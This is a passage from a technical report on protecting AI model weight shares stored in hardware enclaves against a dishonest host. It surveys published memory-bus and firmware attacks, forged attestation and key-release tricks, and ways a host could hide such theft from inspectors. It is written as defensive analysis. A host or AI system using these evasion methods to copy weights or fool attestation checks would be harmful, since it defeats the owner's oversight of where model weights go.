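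First, the encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. Suppose an enclave stores a yes-or-no answer at one address. "Yes" might always cross the bus as 7F3A and "no" as C210. A host that works out which is which can read every later answer at that address without knowing the key. The codes would be different at another address, so the host would have to work them out again.

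The second weakness is a lack of freshness, meaning the processor can't check whether the data it reads is the latest version. *YAVIN* (2026), a paper on secure computing inside memory chips, notes that AES-XTS, the usual encryption method, keeps data confidential but doesn't protect against replay. If an enclave stores a 4 and later replaces it with a 9, an attacker who keeps the old encrypted 4 in place can make the processor continue using the 4, because the old data still decrypts correctly.

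Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers were better protected because their encryption changed with every write, but they supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, Intel weakened the encryption on its servers to raise that limit to 1 TB. This made room for large AI models, but it also made these attacks possible.

Restoring the protection at this size would take a lot of extra storage and processing. The processor would need to keep something like a version number for each block of memory and check it at every read. With an 8-byte number for each 64-byte block, 1 TB of memory would need 125 GB of version numbers, which would themselves need protection.

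### Listening to the bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that they could learn which parts of its memory an enclave was using. They did this by watching the addresses that the processor requested, which it doesn't encrypt. This would reveal little about a weight share, because a neural network layer normally reads its weights in the same order whatever their values. Equipment for this kind of attack also seemed expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite an estimate of about $170,000.

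WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in September 2025, cost far less and obtained more. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the team built its interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The interposer only read traffic on the bus, but the team could still extract the attestation key from a server with Intel's SGX enclaves. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes less than 45 minutes.

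WireTap worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. A month later, researchers at the same universities published TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. Chuang and colleagues tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon server processors and AMD's Zen 5. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The interposer again cost less than $1,000, and the researchers say a hobbyist could build it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

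TEE.fail produced three results that matter for weight shares:

- On an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date attestation status, the researchers extracted the key behind its attestation reports, which let them forge reports.
- They took a private key directly from an enclave that belonged to a blockchain called Secret. This attack didn't involve the attestation key, so better protection for that key alone wouldn't have stopped it.
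- On AMD's processor, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though the processor hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

AMD added the last of these protections because earlier attackers had used software to look for repeated patterns in the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues write that it removes this leak, which is true for an attacker who controls only the hypervisor. But an interposer can still record the encrypted data as it crosses the bus.

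The attacker must also control the server's software. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires a compromised kernel, the core of the operating system. That would be a serious obstacle for a burglar, but a host can install any kernel on its own server, and a virtual machine's attestation report doesn't cover the host's operating system.

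Someone listening on the memory bus probably could not read a share directly. Intel describes the method as building a dictionary that translates encrypted data into plain data, and says it works on "low entropy" data, meaning data with few likely values. A weight share consists of random-looking 64-bit numbers. The processor encrypts them in 16-byte blocks, two numbers to a block, so each block has 2^128 possible values, which is too many for a dictionary.

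But a host that has the wrapped file needs only the wrapping key to decrypt it. The enclave decrypts that key with a temporary private key, and TEE.fail has shown that someone listening on the memory bus can extract some private keys. This attack is plausible, but nobody seems to have tried it on a key-release system for model weights.

### Interfering with memory: Battering RAM and DDRop

An active interposer changes how the memory behaves, so it doesn't depend on recognising encrypted values. Battering RAM (2025) makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker replace an enclave's encrypted data or restore an old version of it. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on the attack, says it costs less than 50 euros and needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

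On Intel's SGX, the attacker could read and write enclave memory in unencrypted form, according to the electronic test equipment maker Keysight (2025). On AMD's servers, the attacker could falsify attestation.

Battering RAM also got around an earlier fix. In 2024 the same team published BadRAM, which caused a similar confusion of addresses, and Intel and AMD responded with software updates, including AMD's startup check of the memory modules. But the Battering RAM interposer behaves normally during startup and then turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers put it (The Hacker News, 2025). An owner therefore could not conclude from a completed startup check that a machine's memory was free of interposers.

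Battering RAM works only with DDR4, because DDR5 sends commands to the memory differently. Attackers could listen to memory traffic on DDR5 servers but apparently could not interfere with it, until researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), citing the researchers, calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

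DDRop silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the memory keeps its old contents and the processor later accepts them as current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that the attack affects Intel's server version of SGX, Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and AMD's equivalent. The parts for one interposer board cost $159 if bought for a batch of ten. This excludes research and assembly, but the team has published its designs, firmware and attack code, so others don't have to repeat the research. An attacker can fit the board in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software.

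The researchers demonstrated two attacks on TDX. In the first, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings. Each attempt to switch on debug mode had a 50% chance of success. The attack left the victim "running unaware with an unmodified attestation status".

For a weight owner, this is the most worrying published result. A key manager that refuses enclaves in debug mode wouldn't stop the attack, because the enclave passes the manager's checks and receives the key before the attack begins. Asking for a new attestation report at a random moment might not reveal the changed setting either, because the request passes through the host's network and the host could delay it until the setting had been restored.

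In the second attack, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted program, and it passed attestation. A host could use this attack to get a wrapping key for a program that saves the share to disk. But the program would have to request the key, so the owner's key manager or log would record one more request than expected. Copying the memory of a running enclave doesn't require a key request, so it wouldn't leave this trace.

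TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity protection, which stops the first attack but not the second. Turning it on would force the host to use the second attack, which creates a record, but would not keep the share safe.

### What each attack leaves behind

The table compares what an inspector or a remote owner could notice. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from how the attack works, not a result the researchers reported.

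| Attack | Physical visit | Visible change while fitted | Change after removal | Change in attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Extra board under a memory module | None (inferred) | Falsified on AMD; none on Intel (inferred) |
| WireTap | Whole attack takes under 45 minutes | Extra board, recording equipment, slower memory | Speed setting on the module may still be changed (inferred) | None in the victim's own reports (inferred) |
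| TEE.fail | Whole attack takes about three minutes | Extra board, recording equipment, slower memory | Speed setting on the module may still be changed (inferred) | None in the victim's own reports (inferred); its status was fully up to date when the researchers took the key |
| DDRop | Fitting takes minutes | Extra board; memory runs at normal speed | None (inferred) | Victim's status unmodified, shown on Intel TDX in its default mode |

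The "none" entries for removal don't rule out scratches or worn contacts, but these marks would be weak evidence because an ordinary repair can leave them too.

WireTap and TEE.fail used old laboratory equipment that couldn't keep up with a modern memory bus, so the researchers had to slow the bus down. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the slowdown makes the tampering easier to notice. Safeheron, a digital-asset security company, says the researchers changed a speed setting stored on the memory module. That setting could outlast the attack, but the host can change it back or throw the module away.

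The host's operating system would show the lower speed, but only to the host. The owner would see it only if the approved program measured its memory speed from inside the enclave and sent the result. A sudden drop would be suspicious, although a faulty memory module could also cause one. This test wouldn't catch DDRop, which runs at the memory's native speed.

Technicians normally have to switch a server off to change its memory modules or fit an interposer. Any enclave on that server stops and has to request its wrapping key again when it restarts. An owner that records key requests would therefore see an unexplained restart, whichever of the four attacks the host was preparing.

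A restart is useful evidence only if restarts are rare and the host has to explain each one. The host could avoid an unexplained restart by fitting the interposer during a real repair or before the first share arrives. Removing the interposer means another shutdown, so a cautious host might leave it in until it retires the server, at the risk of an inspector visiting before then.

While it is in place, an interposer board is much better evidence than anything in the attestation report. An inspector who removes the memory modules should find it, but has to check every one, because Chuang and colleagues needed an interposer on only one module and Intel requires at least eight for these enclaves. Tamper-responding casings around the memory could stop someone from fitting the board, but ordinary servers don't have them.

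Inspectors might also miss an interposer built into a memory module. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention modified modules as one way to attack a server through its supply chain. They also list rogue technicians and access compelled by the authorities, so a host whose server contains an interposer can say that somebody else installed it.

### Physical attacks are outside the manufacturers' promises

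AMD says in its security bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it doesn't plan any mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel also considers them out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update.

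Reasonable arguments support leaving physical attacks out of scope. The manufacturers set these limits before the attacks appeared, and most customers rent servers from large cloud companies with guarded buildings. These customers worry mainly about hackers and other tenants, who can't reach the memory modules. Asad and colleagues argue that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks.

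The companies' descriptions of the benefits can sound broader than that. Valamehr (2026) writes in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, an article for Intel, that TDX aims to protect workloads even against "malicious insiders". That term covers a technician with an interposer as well as an insider who misuses the hypervisor, but only the latter is within the scope.

The distinction makes sense if the danger is a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, since that doesn't give the hacker physical access to the building. But a host that decides to steal its share can send its own technician to the rack, and it also employs the guards who control entry.

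Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain systems that let anyone join with their own server. The designers of those systems wanted to avoid trusting the operators, but used enclaves that rely on the operators for physical security. The researchers were able to impersonate trusted machines in several of these systems. An owner that hands out weight shares would know who its hosts are and could have contracts with them, but it would still depend on their honesty for protection against attacks the hardware isn't designed to prevent.

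The exclusion also makes attestation less useful. A key manager can refuse versions with known software flaws, but it can't require a version that is safe from memory-bus attacks, because no fix exists. Sakurai concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic as of 2026.

Many enclave users have responded by checking where a machine is. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity of each processor it manages, and a verifier checks that the identity in the machine's attestation evidence matches the certificate. This check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The design also covers AMD and Arm processors. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

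Like Google's registry, this doesn't help if the host owns the data centre, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. For weight shares, it might be better for an independent inspector to sign the certificates after looking under the memory modules and sealing the server. The inspector could then revoke a certificate if they found the seal broken on a later visit. The certificate would show that the machine was clean on the day of the inspection, but not that nobody had opened it since.

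### Is GPU memory harder to reach?

All four attacks rely on memory modules that plug into a socket. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have their main memory inside the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer, and opening the package would probably destroy the chip. None of the four teams attacked GPU memory this way.

Sources disagree on whether the GPU also encrypts that memory. *CloakLM* describes it as unencrypted, but according to some accounts, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. A weight owner should assume that the share is readable inside the package unless NVIDIA clearly confirms that the exact GPU model they plan to use encrypts this memory.

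Encryption would help against an attacker who opened the package and connected to the memory without breaking it. Even deterministic encryption might stop the attacker from reading a share, because the numbers in a share are random. Encryption wouldn't stop the attacker from replaying old data unless NVIDIA also protected freshness.

For now, the CPU's virtual machine is an easier target for a host than the GPU's memory, since it handles the readable share before the GPU gets it. An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory, as the DDRop team did on TDX, could look there for the wrapping key or for the keys that encrypt the link to the GPU, and ignore the GPU's memory. The share would then be about as safe as the CPU's plug-in memory modules, however well the GPU's package protected its own contents.

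Checking the GPU's attestation as well doesn't fix this. Chuang and colleagues passed that check while running AI software without any enclave protection, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A verifier therefore needs genuine reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and evidence that the two are in the same machine.

Similar attacks might not work on NVIDIA's newest racks, which use the company's own Vera processors instead of Intel's or AMD's, but none of the four teams tested them. A more thorough solution would be for the GPU to receive the wrapping key directly and unwrap the share itself, so that the CPU never had a readable copy. That would require a different design from the H100's.

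## Software attacks, stolen attestation keys and forged evidence

The host controls its server's software, including the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Researchers have used this control to read protected memory and steal attestation keys without opening the server or installing an interposer that an inspector might find.

Enclaves are supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor, so AMD and Intel usually fix flaws of this kind, unlike the physical attacks they consider out of scope. But a fix doesn't protect a share that the host has already copied, and the theft leaves no physical evidence, such as an extra board or a broken seal.

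### Mior and Skyfall

In November 2026, researchers published two attacks that let a malicious host read data inside AMD's protected virtual machines (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

**Mior** interferes with the server while it starts, when the chip's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A team at ETH Zurich redirected some of this data to a graphics card it controlled. According to the team's own summary, *Mior* (2026), the security processor's checks still passed, although critical protections were missing.

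The hypervisor could then turn on debug mode for a virtual machine that had it turned off, and read or change the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, a malicious virtual machine received the fingerprint of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the wrong software.

An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. An outsider would struggle to get all of these, but a host has them from the start. The team tested only one processor, an AMD Zen 5, and thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. The optional setting that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor didn't prevent the attack.

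**Skyfall**, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of only the hypervisor. When the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's data stays in the processor's cache. *SKYFALL*, the team's summary, explains that the processor uses a short hash of each address to guess where in the cache the data is. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can use one to read data belonging to the other.

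The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. Stealing a wrapping key would be very similar, since both are short keys that unlock a large encrypted file. But the researchers made the test easier by modifying the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. A host couldn't modify an approved program this way without changing the fingerprint. The researchers say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique called SEV-Step to advance the virtual machine in small steps until the key appears in the registers.

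An inspector would probably find very little evidence of either attack afterwards. Mior requires a modified BIOS, but the host can reinstall the official version after the attack. It also requires a restart, but the host could give an innocent reason for it or prepare the server in advance, as with an interposer. Skyfall reads leftover data that soon disappears from the cache. The failed starts might appear in the hypervisor's log, but the host controls it.

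### The root seed of AMD's Milan chips

Mior and Skyfall extract data from a running virtual machine. An attack published in May 2026 instead steals the secret behind a chip's attestation reports.

AMD designed its attestation keys to stop a host from installing old, flawed firmware and passing it off as new. Each chip has a root seed stored in its fuses, and each firmware version gets a different secret derived from that seed. Versions run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the secret *s* for each version is a hash of the secret for the version above it:

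*s*(255) = root seed

*s*(*v* − 1) = hash of *s*(*v*)

Firmware version 20 can hash its own secret to get the secret for version 19, but reversing the hash to get the secret for version 21 is practically impossible. A host that installs version 20 and breaks it can sign reports only for version 20 or older, and a key manager can refuse those.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this protection on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with the current type of enclave. They used a known flaw in old firmware to run their own code on the security processor. They were then able to extract the root seed because AMD had blocked software from reading the seed's fuses but not from writing to them. Anyone with the root seed can calculate the secret for every version and forge reports for any of them, including versions that AMD hasn't released.

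The attacker must have full control of the server's software and be able to replace its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote-management system. The attacker doesn't need to open the machine. Shen and Qin have published their code, so a host wouldn't have to repeat the research.

AMD has not announced a fix for the theft of the seed. It told the researchers that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD's notice about that flaw, says the company mitigated it in 2021 and that the attack isn't possible on modern firmware. AMD's reply doesn't seem to address the problem, because a host can reinstall the old firmware, as Shen and Qin point out. The 2021 fix relied on the chain of hashes to limit what a host could do with the old firmware, and the stolen root seed removes that limit.

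The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Newer AMD chips have an extra check that blocks the first part of it.

**What an inspector could find.** This attack might leave better physical evidence than Mior or Skyfall, because both of Shen and Qin's methods permanently change fuses inside the chip. They don't discuss using these changes as evidence, but their description suggests two tests.

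One method makes the chip trust the attacker's signing key instead of AMD's. The chip would then probably reject AMD's official firmware if an inspector tried to install it. The host might be able to undo this using the chip's fuses for revoking a custom key, but that would mean changing more fuses.

The other method alters the root seed, so the chip would produce attestation keys that don't match the certificates AMD issued for it. The host could hide this from a remote owner by signing reports with the original, stolen seed. An inspector would therefore have to install official firmware and request a report directly from the chip.

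Either test is useful only while the host still has the processor. Once the host has saved the seed, it can destroy the processor and keep forging reports that appear to come from it. An inspector should therefore ask to see the processor.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

The Foreshadow attack stole attestation keys from Intel's SGX in 2018 using only software, and Shen and Qin cite key thefts from AMD's chips in 2019 and 2021. TEE.fail can extract attestation keys from Intel machines through the memory bus. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that DDRop can forge attestation reports on Intel TDX without stealing a key.

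A host with a stolen attestation key can use an ordinary laptop with no protected memory to sign a report stating that the approved program is running on the latest firmware with debug mode off. The signature is valid, so the key manager accepts the report and releases the wrapping key.

A stolen attestation key is more useful to a host than Mior's method of forging reports, which requires a specially prepared AMD server. The key works on any computer until the owner stops accepting it. A host with the key also doesn't need to attack the enclave that holds its share, because the key manager gives the host everything it needs.

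Sakurai notes that the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to the identity of the chip it came from. If the host steals a key from a spare server, its forged reports must therefore carry the identity of that server's chip, which gives the owner the best chance of noticing the forgery.

An owner that accepts AMD's alternative keys for cloud companies, which omit the chip's identity, gives up that chance.

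### One extra key release

Suppose host A has a wrapped share on its disk and runs the approved enclave on a server whose chip the owner has listed as number 17. Host A also has a spare server with chip 52 and has stolen that chip's attestation key.

The host uses an ordinary computer to send the key manager a forged report containing the approved fingerprint and the host's own public key. The key manager sends back the wrapping key, which the host can use to unwrap the file it already has. Only a few kilobytes have crossed the network, and the enclave on chip 17 has kept running.

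The only trace outside the host's control is the extra key release. The owner can spot it by comparing each release with an inventory of machines and a record of their restarts:

| Date | Chip in the report | Host's explanation | What the owner should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 17 | First start | Expected |
| 14 April | 17 | Power cut | Expected, if the enclave really went offline |
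| 9 May | 52 | None | The chip isn't in the inventory |
| 20 May | 17 | None | A second request while the first enclave is still running |

The key manager will refuse the request on 9 May if it checks the inventory before each release. If the owner checks the inventory only later, the owner will find the extra release, but the host will already have the share.

For the request on 20 May, the host must have stolen the key from chip 17 itself. The inventory check doesn't stop this because the chip is on the list. The owner has to notice that the enclave never went offline, so there was no reason for a second request. This is harder if restarts are common. A host with six machines that each restart once a month makes 72 legitimate requests a year, so the owner would need software to compare every request with the machine's activity.

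A host that has the key from chip 17 could avoid the extra release by waiting for a real power cut. When the power returns, the host sends a forged report instead of restarting the genuine enclave, so the owner receives one key request, as expected.

The host then runs the approved program on the same server without any protection. The host can still take part in the protocol because it has the readable share, and it can sign new reports when the owner sends challenges. A host that stole the attestation key before the first share arrived could do this from the first day, and the number of key releases would never look wrong.

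Accountable decryption doesn't solve this, because the log would contain the one entry everyone expects. Sending the wrapping key directly to the GPU would also help, since a forged CPU report would no longer be enough to obtain the key.

Matching key releases to an inventory is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and forces the host to steal a key from a listed chip and wait for a time when a restart would be believable. But a normal number of releases isn't good evidence that the host has done nothing wrong.

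### Connections that end at a different machine

A host may also be able to mislead the owner with a genuine report. Many systems combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. The user checks the enclave's report and then sends data over the encrypted connection, assuming the report and the connection belong to the same machine.

Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that this assumption can be wrong. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying the report. A client could check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. The affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

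Sakurai distinguishes two versions of the problem. In a diversion attack, two machines run enclaves with the same fingerprint, and the attacker steers the connection to the wrong one. In a relay attack, the attacker connects to a genuine enclave and reuses its report in a separate connection with the user.

The key-release steps described earlier protect the wrapping key if an attacker simply diverts it to another machine, because that machine couldn't decrypt it. An owner that skipped this encryption and relied on the TLS connection alone could expose the key to that machine.

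Diversion can also make the evidence misleading. Suppose the owner sends a challenge to a server in Frankfurt. The host could pass the challenge to an identical enclave in another building, which would return a genuine, fresh report. The owner would believe the Frankfurt server was still running normally, although the host might have switched it off to fit an interposer. The owner can prevent this by checking the chip's identity in every report, not just when releasing a key.

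*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another fix, in which the attestation report covers the server's temporary key for the current connection. The user can then check that the key came from the protected environment. This is safer than tying the report to a long-lived key, which an attacker could steal once and reuse.

Sakurai argues that relay attacks on well-designed systems require a leaked private key, and that stealing one would take a physical attack. He deliberately leaves out undiscovered flaws in the enclave. That omission matters for weight shares because Mior and Skyfall can both expose secrets to a host that never touches the memory modules.

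### What updates and revocation can repair

AMD released the first fixes for both November attacks on 12 August, three months before the attacks became public. It issued new enclave firmware for Mior and, for Skyfall, new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. The Hacker News reports that AMD also planned to send server makers firmware updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Owners of affected servers have to get the updates from the server maker.

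The weight owner can't install these updates itself, but its key manager can refuse machines that don't have them. For an earlier attack called Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest firmware version that a secure machine's attestation should show for each chip generation. According to AMD's notice about a microcode flaw, a virtual machine can also use its attestation report to confirm that the fix is active (AMD).

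This rule should hold even if the host can use Mior to forge a fingerprint. Each firmware version has a different secret, so the old firmware doesn't have the new version's key and can't sign a report as that version. The rule fails if the host has stolen a Milan chip's root seed, because the host can then sign as any version. The safest policy is to refuse all Milan chips.

Updates also limit the damage from the theft of an ordinary attestation key. Sakurai writes that these keys change whenever the manufacturer updates the security-critical firmware, so a key manager that requires the latest version will reject reports signed with an old key. But the host can still try to steal the new key, and the TEE.fail attack worked on a fully updated Intel machine.

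The manufacturer can revoke a particular chip's certificate, or an organisation that keeps its own list of accepted chips can remove that chip from it. Either step stops later key releases, but only after somebody has discovered the theft, and stealing an attestation key may leave no evidence. For Intel machines, Sakurai suggests resetting the stored platform information when an organisation first installs them. This could remove the risk from keys stolen before delivery, but not from keys that the host steals later.

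**A fix does not show that earlier shares were safe.** AMD released the Fabricked fix for the tested chip's generation on 26 November 2025, and Mior also worked on firmware from before that fix. The first fix for Mior came on 12 August 2026, so a host with such a chip could have used the attack for at least eight and a half months if it had discovered the flaw itself.

Suppose the owner sent a share to that host in March 2026, the hypervisor read memory in April, and the owner received an up-to-date attestation report in September. That report would not show the April read, and the host could have used Mior to forge its earlier reports.

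This is likely to happen again. Mior is at least the third attack in about a year to corrupt the same memory-ownership table during startup, after RMPocalypse and Fabricked. The team says the flaw is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix. An owner should expect to learn from time to time that every host with a certain chip could have copied the owner's share during the previous months.

The owner can respond by replacing all the shares. In the earlier example, host A held 201 and host B held 60, which add up to 261 and wrap to 5. The owner could replace them with 90 and 171, which have the same sum. If host A had secretly copied its old share, combining that 201 with B's new share of 171 would give 372, which wraps to 116 instead of 5, so the old copy is useless with the new share.

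This works only if host B hasn't copied its old share as well. B may still have the old wrapped file, so the owner also has to delete the old wrapping key everywhere. If both hosts copied their shares before the replacement, they already have the weights. Both hosts are less likely to have copied their shares if they use different hardware.

### Proofs of where a machine is

An owner can also ask for one of the location proofs described earlier. Proof of Cloud relies on a second security chip in the server, and TEE Anchor relies on a certificate for each processor.

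Proof of Cloud is the slower of the two but still practical for key release. Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds to get a signed report from a virtual security chip and 550 milliseconds from a physical one, a delay that hardly matters for a check made when a server starts.

TEE Anchor is easier to use when the hosts have different hardware, although Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no suitable Arm servers were available. AMD's keys for cloud companies and Intel's ownership statements serve a similar purpose, but each covers only its own manufacturer's enclaves.

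How much such a proof helps depends on what the attacker controls:

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What a location proof adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen attestation key | A machine somewhere else | The key manager can refuse it, because its chip isn't on the list |
| Host that rents protected virtual machines | The software inside those virtual machines | Attacking the hardware or hypervisor would normally require help from the cloud company |
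| Host that rents a whole server | The hypervisor, and possibly the firmware | An interposer is unlikely, but Skyfall may still work |
| Host that owns the data centre | The building, hardware and software | Very little |

The easiest attacker to stop is an outsider who steals an attestation key from a second-hand server, because they can't make the key match a chip in a known data centre. Sakurai designed TEE Anchor to stop this attack, and it should work even though the attacker can forge reports.

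A host that rents a whole server is a harder case because the host controls the hypervisor even if the building is secure. On such servers, the system built by Rezabek and colleagues also checks that nobody has altered the hypervisor. This would help if the owner allowed only hypervisors it trusted, but the system doesn't yet work on AMD's machines, which are the ones that Mior and Skyfall affect.

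If the host owns the data centre, the proof depends on the honesty of the party it is meant to check. The host could certify a machine in its own workshop as easily as one in a guarded hall. It could also steal the attestation key from a properly certified server, and reports forged with that key would still match the server's certificate.

A registry that the host doesn't control would be better. Sakurai describes one run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations record which chips are at which locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and checks such as a visit by a member or tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with TEE Anchor, but the cost seems reasonable for a few hosts holding a very valuable model. A host couldn't add a workshop machine to this registry by itself. It could still use software to attack a listed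 machine, because the checks don't cover what the machine's hypervisor does.

Location proofs could also reveal when one cloud company has physical access to several shares of split weights. If hosts A and B both rent servers from the same company, it could pool their shares without either host's help, and separate contracts with A and B wouldn't show that they share a provider. With location proofs, the owner could refuse to release the keys until enough shares were in data centres with different operators that no single operator could reach the threshold.

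## How likely a trace is to be found, and what it proves

The host controls the building and its records, so the weight owner can rely only on what an outside inspector finds on a visit and what the hardware or key manager reports directly to the owner, such as a signed log or an unexpected key release.

Other hosts can also detect misbehaviour, but only some kinds. In the signing system that Haller and colleagues built, the hosts verify each combined result. If it is wrong, they try different combinations of contributions until they find the bad one, which exposes a host that has broken its enclave and is sending false results. A host that only copies its share keeps sending correct results, so the copying doesn't trigger this search.

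### How outsiders watch the internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures that let computers check the answers. These signatures form a chain that starts with a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in HSMs at guarded sites in Virginia and California.

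Much like a host, the operator controls the building and employs most of the people who enter it, so it has to involve outsiders whenever it uses the key. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, sets the rules in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Activating an HSM takes three of seven officers, and none of the seven may belong to the operator, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's address file. Between key ceremonies, the meetings at which the key is used, the HSMs and the smart cards that activate them stay in numbered tamper-evident bags inside safes.

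Like the numbers on seals, the numbers on the bags stop anyone from replacing a torn bag unnoticed. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), written for a similar key, the administrator reads out the number on the bag and the serial number of the HSM, and a witness confirms that both match the script from the previous ceremony. For the root key, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also allows outside witnesses to attend under escort.

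People who didn't attend a ceremony can check its records later. The files for the latest one, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), include the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras and the logs of the signing computer and the HSM. One purpose of the August ceremony was to destroy two old HSMs, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate of their destruction. A weight owner would want similar proof for retired servers and memory modules, since a host could otherwise throw away the evidence.

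Even with these safeguards, the operator's staff could, in an emergency, drill open the boxes that hold the smart cards, tear the bags and use the cards themselves (Internet Society, 2015). The outside officers inspect the bags to see whether this has happened. Hardware binding similarly aims to ensure that copying the weights leaves evidence.

ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance that enough people would collude at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of them are dishonest. This is easy to check for the normal way of using an HSM, which takes three of the seven officers and one person from each of four other positions. If two people can fill each position, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance of this in all four positions is about 0.009%, and the chance that at least three of the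 seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying the two gives about one in three million.

This calculation assumes that people turn dishonest independently. If a manager could order everyone except the outside officers to cooperate, only the 0.38%, or about one in 270, would remain. An owner of weight shares has the same problem with hosts that use identical hardware.

### Why a running server is harder to inspect

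The root key is idle for most of the year. Each ceremony produces signatures for a whole quarter, so nobody needs to open the bags in between. But a weight share has to be in the server's memory whenever the model runs.

DNSSEC has a second key that is closer to this case. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) notes that Verisign uses this key to sign the root's address file every day. Daily use makes it impractical for three volunteers from around the world to meet and open a bag each time.

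Repairs are a further problem because, unlike root ceremonies, they can't be scheduled months ahead. At the 5% yearly repair rate assumed earlier, a rack of 72 GPUs will need about four repairs a year, which is as many as there are root ceremonies. Unless an inspector attends each repair, the host can fit an interposer unobserved and use the repair as an innocent explanation for the restart.

In early 2020, a lock failed during planned maintenance, and workers had to drill into a safe that held one of the root key's HSMs. The hole would have looked like a burglary to anyone who didn't know about the maintenance. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) describes the work and includes a photograph of it. A data centre that repairs machines every week is unlikely to document each repair so thoroughly.

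*Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* is a mailing-list discussion about how to hold a key ceremony if the usual people can't attend. One participant asked how anyone could prove that nothing bad happened after the cameras were off if a few people still had a pile of keys. Those people could put numbered seals over the locks and sign them, but the participant objected that the security would then depend on stickers and the signature of the same person who held the keys. Seals that a host fits and signs on its own servers would have the same weakness.

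### The chance of catching at least one host

Suppose *k* hosts each have to extract a share before they can rebuild the weights. Each extraction leaves a trace with probability *q*, and if there is a trace, an inspection finds it with probability *d*. The chance of catching one particular host is therefore *qd*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *qd*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of missing all *k* hosts is (1 − *qd*)^*k*, so

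P(at least one trace found) = 1 − (1 − *qd*)^*k*.

If *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, an inspector has a 30% chance of catching any one host. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either for enclaves. The chance of catching at least one host is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, with two hosts and about 66% with three. Reaching 90% would take seven hosts. A higher threshold makes detection more likely because more hosts have to take the risk.

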